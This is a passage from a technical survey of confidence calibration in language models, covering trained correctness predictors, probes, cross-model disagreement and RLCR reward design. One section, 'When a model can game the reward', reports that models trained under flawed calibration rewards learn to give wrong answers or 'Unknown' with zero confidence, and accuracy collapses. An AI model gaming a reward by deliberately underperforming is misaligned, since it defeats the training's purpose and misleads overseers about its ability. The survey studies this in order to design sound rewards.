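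The general predictor did less well on a new dataset, where it still ranked answers well but its confidence was at the wrong level. Xia and colleagues found the same with much smaller text predictors. After training on MMLU, the general predictor had an AUROC of 0.896 on TriviaQA answers, matching the 0.895 of a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105 compared with 0.023. Fitting a smooth curve from its confidence to accuracy on 5% of the TriviaQA data, around 700 graded answers, reduced the ECE to 0.031. Training on both datasets together improved AUROC on each, but raised the ECE on Llama's TriviaQA answers from 0.029 to 0.046.

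A predictor calibrated on some models is not always calibrated on others either. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trained one predictor on about 32,000 graded answers from seven newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3. The questions came from 20 benchmarks, some with images. On those models' answers to new questions, the predictor's AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.610 for stated confidence. On 13 models absent from training, among them GPT-6 Astra, its AUROC averaged 0.814. But on the four open-weight models used to test recalibration, including Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, its ECE was 0.259. Refitting on 100 graded answers from each model reduced it to 0.058.

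The most likely reason for the difference is that Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B resembled the eight training models and answered the same benchmark, while most of the four open-weight models were far weaker than any model in Pinocchio's training set. The mix of training models also affected the ranking. Pinocchio had a mean AUROC of only 0.649 on eleven unseen models when trained on its four strongest sources alone, and adding three weaker sources raised it to 0.814.

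Averages over several models can also hide poor calibration on one of them. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) applied a fixed predictor to software agents absent from its training data. The differences between agents were small overall, but its success forecasts for GPT-5 mini and its failure forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6 remained miscalibrated in every recheck on the benchmark.

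### Selective answering

A system with selective answering gives an answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise declines or passes the question to a person. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

Llama 3 70B, for example, answers 783 of every 1,000 MMLU questions correctly. Answering every question gives full coverage and a risk of 21.7%. A system that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones could give all 783 right answers and 41 wrong ones while keeping its risk below 5%, so the highest possible coverage at that risk is about 82%. Real confidence scores separate them imperfectly, so the system must decline more questions to stay at 5%.

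Coverage at a given risk depends on how well the confidences rank the answers. Calibration helps a developer choose the threshold. If the confidences are calibrated, the average confidence of the answers above the threshold equals their accuracy, so the developer can estimate the risk before grading any answers.

Xiao and colleagues report that, at 5% risk, the general predictor gave 30.0% more coverage than Llama 3 70B's own token-probability confidence, P(True), and 10.8% more than a predictor trained on Llama 3 70B alone. They do not say whether these are percentage points or relative increases. The 10.8% figure is a better guide to what pooling adds, because the 30.0% figure is measured against P(True), which ranked answers very poorly (AUROC 0.584).

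### The case for special self-knowledge

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that self-knowledge is hard to detect on ordinary test sets because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The models they compared had the same outcome, right or wrong, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Suppose an outside model could perfectly predict which questions it would get right itself but had no information about the target model. Its predictions would still be correct for the target on about 80% of factual questions.

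Researchers trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using activations at the end of the question from either the target or another model. They then compared the probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, two sets of factual questions, the target's own activations gave a higher AUROC for all four targets, by 0.015 to 0.034. They gave no such advantage on mathematics. Whether a model can recall a fact depends on its training, but any competent model may be able to judge how hard a mathematics problem is. The advantage on factual questions also grew in the later layers, which is consistent with this explanation.

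This is the best evidence that a model has some private information about its accuracy, but the amount is small. The paper's percentages imply that the probes on the target's own activations had AUROCs of about 0.49 to 0.57 on these questions, close to chance. The way the questions were selected also handicaps the outside probe, because any signal about the outside model's own success now pushes the probe's predictions in the wrong direction. On the full factual test sets, the difference between the two probes ranged from −0.014 to +0.021.

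The experiment with Qwen and Llama does not rule out an effect of this size. It used whole MMLU test sets, where difficulty shared across models dominates, and self-prediction still had a small advantage when the answer was hidden, which is the direction Ashuach and colleagues would expect. The experiment also compared only what adapters could learn from a single reading of the text. Agreement among samples is often informative, but an outside predictor cannot tell from one answer whether the target would give the same answer again.

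The general predictor also has trouble with target models that have more knowledge than it does. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same model saved at different points in pre-training. It selected questions that one version answered correctly and another did not, so question difficulty could not explain the difference. Confidences copied from an earlier version had AUROCs above 0.8 on full test sets but exactly 0.5 on the selected questions. A high AUROC on an ordinary test set is therefore little evidence that confidence follows a model's current knowledge.

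On the selected questions, the published Generalized Correctness Model matched an adapter trained on the tested versions of Olmo 3 7B. It did much worse than adapters trained on Marin 8B and Olmo 3 32B, where Qwen3-8B itself more often could not answer correctly. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues conclude that it distinguished right answers from wrong ones largely through its own ability to answer the questions, and that a fixed outside predictor cannot keep up as models improve.

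Pinocchio complicates that conclusion, because a version with 0.8 billion parameters ranked frontier models' answers about as well as the version with 8 billion. A model that small can hardly answer expert questions itself, but it can use other clues, including the name of the benchmark. Without the names of the benchmark and the target, the larger version's AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.813.

Research on other kinds of self-knowledge is also divided. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help predict that behaviour better than another model's explanations do, even when the other model is stronger. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that a model's description of itself predicted its behaviour no better than other models' descriptions of themselves did. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traces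 a model's stated confidence to an assessment that the model stores just after finishing its answer, which contains information beyond the token probabilities. This is evidence of an internal signal, but it doesn't show that another model reading the same answer would judge its correctness less accurately. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence on privileged access as mixed.

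### CalibFormer: confidence without reading the question

A general predictor that reads questions and answers can learn associations that hold only for its training topics. CalibFormer, the small network from Dhar and colleagues, avoids this because it takes no text as input. It works only on classification tasks, and uses the labelled examples in the prompt as a short test of the target model.

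The target model goes through the examples in order and predicts each label from the ones before it. At each position, CalibFormer receives five numbers:

- the probability of the target's leading label
- the probability of its second choice
- whether its previous prediction was right
- the probability it had given to the correct label on that previous example
- the squared shortfall of that probability from 1

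Suppose the target gives its top label a probability of 0.90 and its second 0.06, after getting the previous example wrong with 0.20 on the correct label. The five numbers are 0.90, 0.06, 0, 0.20 and 0.64. They have the same meaning for any model and any set of labels. CalibFormer uses the whole sequence to estimate its confidence in the target's final prediction.

Dhar and colleagues trained it on ten tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. During training they ignored its errors on the first five positions, so it would learn to use the target's record in the prompt instead of memorising typical accuracies. They also altered some of the probabilities and labels to imitate models better or worse calibrated than those three.

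The table gives average ECE on new tasks and new models, with examples chosen at random. The middle column shows results for the better of two ways of fitting a temperature to the same labelled examples. The Gemini row covers four tasks, and the other rows cover eight.

| Target model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
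| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 |

The labelled examples themselves provide most of the improvement, since temperature scaling also removes much of the error. CalibFormer's further gain is consistent across the four models. A simpler version that uses only the leading probability and the record of right and wrong predictions did almost as well, with an average ECE of 0.055 instead of 0.054 over the three open-weight models. Adding a numerical representation of the input text raised average ECE to 0.085, because the network then memorised features of its training topics.

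CalibFormer can slightly worsen the calibration of a model that is already well calibrated. On one product-review task, with examples chosen for their similarity to the input, Qwen3.5 9B's ECE rose from 0.043 to 0.063. The method also needs a probability for every label, or an estimate from repeated samples, so it is unsuitable for scoring free text directly. A yes-or-no check of a free-text answer is a classification task, so a developer could put about 20 graded answers in the prompt and apply CalibFormer to the check. Dhar and colleagues did not test this.

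## What trained confidence tracks on unfamiliar questions

Predictors trained on graded answers often still rank answers well on a new dataset, but their confidence becomes too high or too low overall, as the Generalized Correctness Model's did on TriviaQA. They may have learned to track something that usually accompanies a right answer, such as how strongly the model favours it, instead of correctness itself. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* by training each of ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict its own accuracy on a question before answering it. They then examined what the predictions tracked on other topics.

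### Accuracy and consistency

The questions were multiple choice, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning, so the researchers could read everything they needed from the probabilities of the option letters. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

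$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln M}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \ln p_j$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy, which is zero when one option has all the probability and $\ln M$ when all options have equal probability. Consistency therefore ranges from 0 when the probability is spread evenly to 1 when it is all on one option.

In the invented example below, a model answers each four-option question ten times, and the share of samples choosing each option stands in for that option's probability. The last column shows the confidence of an imaginary predictor that has learned to track only how consistent the answers are. Its confidence rises linearly with consistency, from 0.25 (chance level) to 1.

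| Ten samples | Accuracy | Consistency | Confidence from consistency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer ten times | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right answer seven times, each wrong option once | 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Right answer three times, wrong options three, two and two times | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Same wrong answer ten times | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model in the last row looks as reliable as the one in the first. The predictor receives the same signal for both, so rescaling can only lower their confidence scores by the same amount. The right amount depends on how often fully consistent answers are wrong on that topic.

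### Close to the training questions and far from them

Yax and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter and a linear readout from the last layer to minimise the squared gap between predicted and actual accuracy. They used science questions from MMLU-Pro, medical questions from MedMCQA and generated arithmetic questions, and held out whole topics for testing. The medical test topics were ophthalmology, physiology and skin. For arithmetic, they trained on harder multiplication and easy addition and tested on easy multiplication, so the test questions were close to the training ones.

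On the held-out topics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. The 0.04 is a weak baseline because it comes from percentages that the models wrote within five tokens, in reply to plain text without the usual chat formatting. The 0.73 comes from the trained readout.

The improvement hid a difference between subjects in whether trained confidence tracked accuracy or consistency more closely. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, trained confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Its plot against accuracy was U-shaped, because confidence was high on questions the model nearly always got right and also on many it nearly always got wrong. Confidence never fell below 25%. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Averaged over all ten models, the correlation with accuracy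 was 0.12 lower than with consistency on the science and medical sets, and 0.27 higher on arithmetic.

Confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic only in models trained on similar arithmetic. Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on every dataset. Confidence followed consistency when models trained on arithmetic answered science and medicine questions, and also when models trained on science or medicine answered arithmetic questions. The second result suggests that the accuracy tracking did not arise just because arithmetic is easier to judge.

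They also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions lay from its 100 nearest training questions, using numerical representations of the text. Confidence came closer to consistency rather than accuracy as this distance increased. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation between questions.

The models' confidence began to track consistency early in training. On science and medicine, further training made confidence match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but confidence on the held-out topics still tracked consistency. By then, the models seem to have been memorizing how accurate they were on particular questions. If so, more training on the same topics is unlikely to improve calibration on other topics, and a developer who holds out random questions instead of whole topics could mistake this memorization for a general skill.

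The model computes its option scores in the last layer, so a readout there might pick up consistency directly. To test this, the researchers retrained everything with the readout halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency on science and medicine, so this tracking evidently does not depend on the last layer. On arithmetic, confidence had tracked accuracy more closely than consistency, but this difference almost disappeared with the earlier readout. The overall correlation between confidence and accuracy fell to 0.55.

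These results cover only small models, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on questions answered without reasoning, but they fit EliCal's success in learning agreement among samples first and correctness afterwards. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) similarly links the confidence that models write out more closely to their choice to answer or opt out than to whether the answer is right.

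### How often models are consistently wrong

The case in the last row of the example is common on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs by 53 students, who drew 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. On several questions, every sample in every student's run gave the same wrong option. In a smaller check on Claude Opus 4.7, with ten samples for each of 48 questions, at least 80% of the samples agreed on 88% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 36% of those.

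Part of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content as before on only 56% of questions. Anyone who uses agreement to measure confidence on multiple-choice questions should therefore shuffle the options between samples. Ding also found a few questions whose answer key looked wrong, which somewhat inflates the measured error rate.

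### Correctness or the model's own judgement

A probe that predicts correctness from a model's activations may have a similar fault. Models usually endorse their right answers and reject their wrong ones, so a probe could score well by predicting whether the model endorses an answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated correctness from endorsement by looking at right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses. In one example, a model calculates 14 × 14 as 197 and then gives an 86% probability to "yes" when asked whether that is correct.

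Lu sampled eight answers per question from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and kept questions with both a right and a wrong answer. The models then judged one right and one wrong answer per question, and Lu dropped any judgement between 30% and 70%. Lu took the activations from the end of the answer, before the model saw the request for a judgement. Subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones gives a direction, and an answer scores higher the further its activations lie along it.

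Lu calculated this direction on mathematics and tested it on questions about film actors, then did the reverse. In all eight tests, the direction scored wrong answers the model had endorsed above correct answers it had rejected in 57% to 87% of pairs. A direction that detects correctness should score the correct answers higher.

Lu calculated separate directions for judgement and correctness. The judgement direction compares endorsed with rejected answers while balancing right and wrong ones. The correctness direction compares right with wrong answers while balancing endorsed and rejected ones. Across subjects, the judgement direction predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction predicted the grade with an AUROC of 0.17 to 0.44, worse than chance in every case. The results followed the same pattern when Lu applied the directions to MMLU and TruthfulQA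 without refitting them.

The choice of test cases explains part of this result. Every endorsed answer among the conflicts is wrong, so any probe that draws on the model's judgement must do badly there. The same probe could do well on ordinary questions, where judgement and correctness mostly agree, and Lu does not estimate how common conflicts are in normal use. The directions were also simple averages, and a trained adapter might detect correctness better. But even when the training and test questions came from the same subject, the correctness direction beat chance in only one of eight tests. A probe that works on new subjects may therefore be detecting the model's opinion rather than correctness, and developers need confidently endorsed errors in the test set to find out.

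### From French to other languages

Confidence transfers fairly well between languages. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's short free-text answers in French were right, then applied it unchanged to five other languages. The probe takes a weighted average of the activations from all layers. The table gives results for Qwen3 8B on MKQA, a set of human-translated questions in many languages, using activations from the end of the answer.

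| Test language | Answers right | AUROC, trained on French | AUROC, trained on test language | ECE, trained on French | ECE, trained on test language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
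| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

In Spanish and Russian, the French probe ranked answers about as well as a probe trained on the language itself. On a second benchmark, its AUROC was 0.78 in French and between 0.72 and 0.75 in all five new languages, including Japanese. Kyriakou and colleagues find that ranking generally gets worse as the new language gets more distant from the training language, while calibration depends more on how the model's accuracy differs between the two.

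The French probe's ranking of answers transferred well to the five new languages, but its confidence values did not. In each language, its Brier score on MKQA was worse than the score from always using the model's accuracy in that language as the confidence (in Spanish, 0.19 compared with 0.15). The average likelihood of the answer's tokens, which needs no training, ranked answers about as well as the probe in Spanish (0.81) and much better in Japanese (0.81), though it was far more overconfident.

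The transfer probably succeeded because little besides the language changed. Both benchmarks contain the same questions in every language, and the probe relied mostly on middle layers, where a model represents different languages in similar ways. A translated question may therefore be closer to the training data than a question on a new topic. The experiment did not test conflicts like Lu's, so the signal that transferred between languages could be the model's own judgement.

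### Asking other models

A predictor that follows consistency needs outside evidence to catch a firm error, and other models can supply some. In March 2026, MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* reported on a method that compares a target model's answers with those of similar models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, calculate three quantities from the similarity in meaning between pairs of answers:

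$$\begin{aligned}
\text{self-disagreement} &= 1 - \text{average similarity among the target's own answers}\\
\text{total uncertainty} &= 1 - \text{average similarity between the target's and the other models' answers}\\
\text{cross-model term} &= \text{total uncertainty} - \text{self-disagreement}
\end{aligned}$$

They call self-disagreement aleatoric uncertainty and the cross-model term epistemic uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the target is the right model to trust. Adding the two cancels self-disagreement, so the total measures how far the target's answers differ from the other models' answers.

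If similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, the model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a self-disagreement of 0. If three of four other models give the right answer and one repeats the mistake, the average similarity across models is 0.25 and the total uncertainty is 0.75, which flags the error. If all four repeat the mistake, the total is 0.

The main tests used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Hamidieh told MIT News that choosing models from different companies was the easiest way to get varied but credible answers, and worked better than more complex approaches. Over ten tasks, including trivia, translation, summarisation and mathematics, total uncertainty had a pooled AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.707 for self-disagreement. The largest gain was 0.15, on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to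 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The cross-model term was most useful for answers with little self-disagreement. Among the 5% with the least, it was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

The comparison gave each method ten samples, either two from each of five models or ten from the target model alone. Using five models means running or paying for several models, though MIT News reports that measuring total uncertainty often took fewer queries than measuring self-disagreement. The resulting score ranks answers, but converting it into a calibrated probability would still require graded answers.

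Disagreement between models, like disagreement among one model's samples, can be a false alarm when a question has several good answers. When the target model is more accurate than its peers, their errors also make its correct answers look doubtful. On school mathematics, where Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five models, the AUROC fell from 0.727 to 0.626 when Hamidieh and colleagues added the cross-model term.

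### Errors that models share

The method misses errors that every model makes, as Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge. Such errors are common. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of the 15 GPQA questions both missed, as Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14, and as Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. From their habits in choosing letters alone, the models would be expected to agree on 27% to 38% of these questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models agree more on wrong answers when they come from the same developer or are more accurate, so comparing models may catch fewer errors as models improve.

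Voting does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing developers helps less than one might expect. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that both accept a false claim is

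$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each err 20% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors, where both models are wrong, only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one of the models with one that errs 10% of the time reduces them to 6.3%. In tests of 15 open-weight models, where a simple probe read each model's verdicts from its activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of probe, shared errors rose slightly.

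Some errors that two models share can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they share at least one error. In the models' written verdicts, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false, and this check proved at least 11% false without labels. The check misses errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

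A detector trained on graded examples can look for shared errors, but like the other predictors, it does worse on unfamiliar questions. Its AUROC for finding these errors was 0.82 on datasets it had trained on and between 0.64 and 0.66 on new ones.

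## Rewarding the answering model for calibrated confidence: RLCR

The predictors described so far score an answer after the target model has written it. The main alternative is to train the target model to state a calibrated confidence along with each answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which adds a penalty based on the Brier score to the usual reward for a correct answer.

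### Why honesty and accuracy both pay

Let $z$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $c$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

A right answer at 0.9 confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 0.9 confidence but only 0.01 at 0.1. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\right] = p - \left[(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

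The middle step is the identity that makes the Brier score strictly proper. The expected reward is therefore highest, at $p^2$, when the model reports its confidence honestly ($c = p$). Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

If the reward depends only on correctness, its expected value is the probability $p$ that the answer is right, regardless of the confidence the model states, so training does nothing to correct overconfidence. RLCR also rewards calibration, so for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%.

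RLCR also gives the model less incentive to improve on the hardest questions than a correctness reward does. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the expected RLCR reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A correctness reward adds 0.10 in both cases. The expected RLCR reward still increases with $p$, so the model never gains by doing worse.

### Results on HotpotQA and six unseen datasets

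Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed both paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so the model often had to guess or rely on memory. The model wrote 32 responses to each question, each with its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A program graded the answers, about 640,000 in total.

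For comparison, they trained the same base model with a correctness reward alone. They then fine-tuned another copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a classifier to predict which of that model's answers were right.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unseen | ECE, unseen | AUROC, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
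| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR removed nearly all the calibration error without clearly reducing accuracy (the 0.9-point difference is within the margin of error), but its average ECE was still 0.21 on the six datasets absent from training.

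| Unseen dataset | RLCR accuracy | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, separate classifier | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
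| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

RLCR was overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, which fits the familiar hard-easy pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. Its calibration error on CommonsenseQA was 0.30, too large to come from overconfidence when only 9% of its answers were wrong. The model trained on correctness alone looks well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it states 85% to 100% confidence on every dataset and is right about 90% of the time on this one.

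On the unseen datasets, RLCR's confidences had an average Brier score of 0.21. Always stating RLCR's own accuracy on each dataset would have scored better, at 0.17, and RLCR's confidences beat this constant only on TriviaQA. The constant is a demanding comparison because setting it requires graded answers from each dataset, but it shows how far off RLCR's level of confidence was. RLCR's ranking of answers by confidence transferred better, with an AUROC of 0.68 on the unseen datasets against 0.69 on HotpotQA.

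### RLCR against a separate classifier

On unseen data, RLCR beat the classifier slightly on ECE and clearly on AUROC, where it scored higher on all six datasets. A second classifier, trained on squared error instead of NLL, had an ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA and 0.63 on GSM8K, because it gave low confidence to answers on both.

These classifiers were trained only on HotpotQA answers, whereas Kapoor and colleagues used graded answers from 16 datasets, so the comparison does not test an auxiliary model at its best. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics benchmarks, but the classifier had a higher AUROC (0.78 versus 0.67). The classifier's main disadvantage is that it requires running a second large model on every answer.

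The reward contributed more to RLCR's calibration than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, the trained model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the correctness-trained model for an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### When a model can game the reward

A reward for calibration alone is $-(c-z)^2$, and an honest report earns $-p(1-p)$ on average. This is highest when $p$ is 0 or 1, so a model can get a perfect score by writing a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained on this reward, accuracy fell to zero.

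Adding a correctness reward prevents this only if it is large enough. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, derive the general condition. Suppose a right answer earns $f(c)$ and a wrong one earns $g(c)$, and honesty is the best policy. The expected reward for an honest report then changes with $p$ at the rate

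$$\frac{d}{dp}\bigl[p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)\bigr] = f(p) - g(p)$$

A reward function favors accuracy if a right answer never receives less reward than a wrong one given with the same confidence. RLCR meets this condition because, at stated confidence $p$, a right answer receives $2p$ more reward than a wrong one, and $2p$ is never negative.

Doubling the Brier term breaks the condition, because the expected reward for an honest report becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. A model with a 30% chance of being right would get an average reward of -0.12 for trying and 0 for writing "Unknown" with zero confidence. With a logarithmic penalty of the same weight as the correctness reward, giving up yields more reward than trying when the chance of being right is below about 65%.

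Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with each reward. The table gives its accuracy on their version of HotpotQA, which has paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with a doubled Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with a logarithmic term | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

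As the theory predicts, the doubled Brier term did proportionally more damage on harder questions. Both gameable rewards drove accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but the doubled Brier term did no visible harm on the easier BigMath. Damani and colleagues had tried the logarithmic term on HotpotQA, where accuracy fell by only 2.6 points. Testing a reward on one dataset therefore cannot show that it is safe.

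Meeting the condition does not guarantee good accuracy either, because it only concerns which behaviour earns the highest reward, and training may not find that behaviour. One reward that meets the condition, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions from 53% to 33%.

### Rewards that lean one way

Honest confidence can be the best report under two rewards that punish mistakes differently. Under RLCR, a report that is 0.2 too high costs the same as one that is 0.2 too low. Tan and colleagues designed rewards without this symmetry. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected losses are:

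| Reward | Cost of stating 0.9 | Cost of stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One that leans towards overconfidence | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| The Brier-logarithmic hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

A model that learned perfectly would state 0.7 under all three. Real training falls short of that, and the remaining errors tend to be in the direction that is penalized less. Across three small models, training with rewards at the overconfident end of the range generally produced more overconfidence. The exception was Qwen3 4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted answers distorted its accuracy.

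A developer could use such a reward where a confident mistake is especially harmful. It would not fix RLCR's calibration errors on unseen datasets, because the model was overconfident on SimpleQA but underconfident on CommonsenseQA. A reward that lowered confidence on SimpleQA would probably make the underconfidence on CommonsenseQA worse.

### A narrow range of starting confidences

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidences that the model states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers had high confidences too.

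If a model states the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, training changes the raw score $\eta_i$ behind that value in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the model's current average reward. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.9 in 98% of samples and 0.3 in the other 2%. The honest value earns far more, but the push towards it is only about 0.007. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.09, about 13 times as strong. In a group of eight responses, the honest value would not appear at all 85% of the time.

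Accordingly, RLCR training on Qwen3-8B lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC, and the model kept choosing among a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a set of university-level science problems, than on MATH-500, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The result seems to depend on the starting model. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B learned to use the whole range of confidences, and its ECE on HotpotQA ended at 0.03. The ECE of Qwen3-8B ended at 0.23 after the same kind of training.

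Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between its own grade and the share of the 50 that were right. If 30 are right, the target is 0.8 for each right response and 0.3 for each wrong one, so the average target across all 50 is still 0.6. Because most raw targets are exactly 0 or 1, the researchers draw equal numbers of examples for every target value. The model is trained on only the confidence in wrong responses, not the reasoning.

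The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight general ones. All the training used mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | Accuracy, general | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
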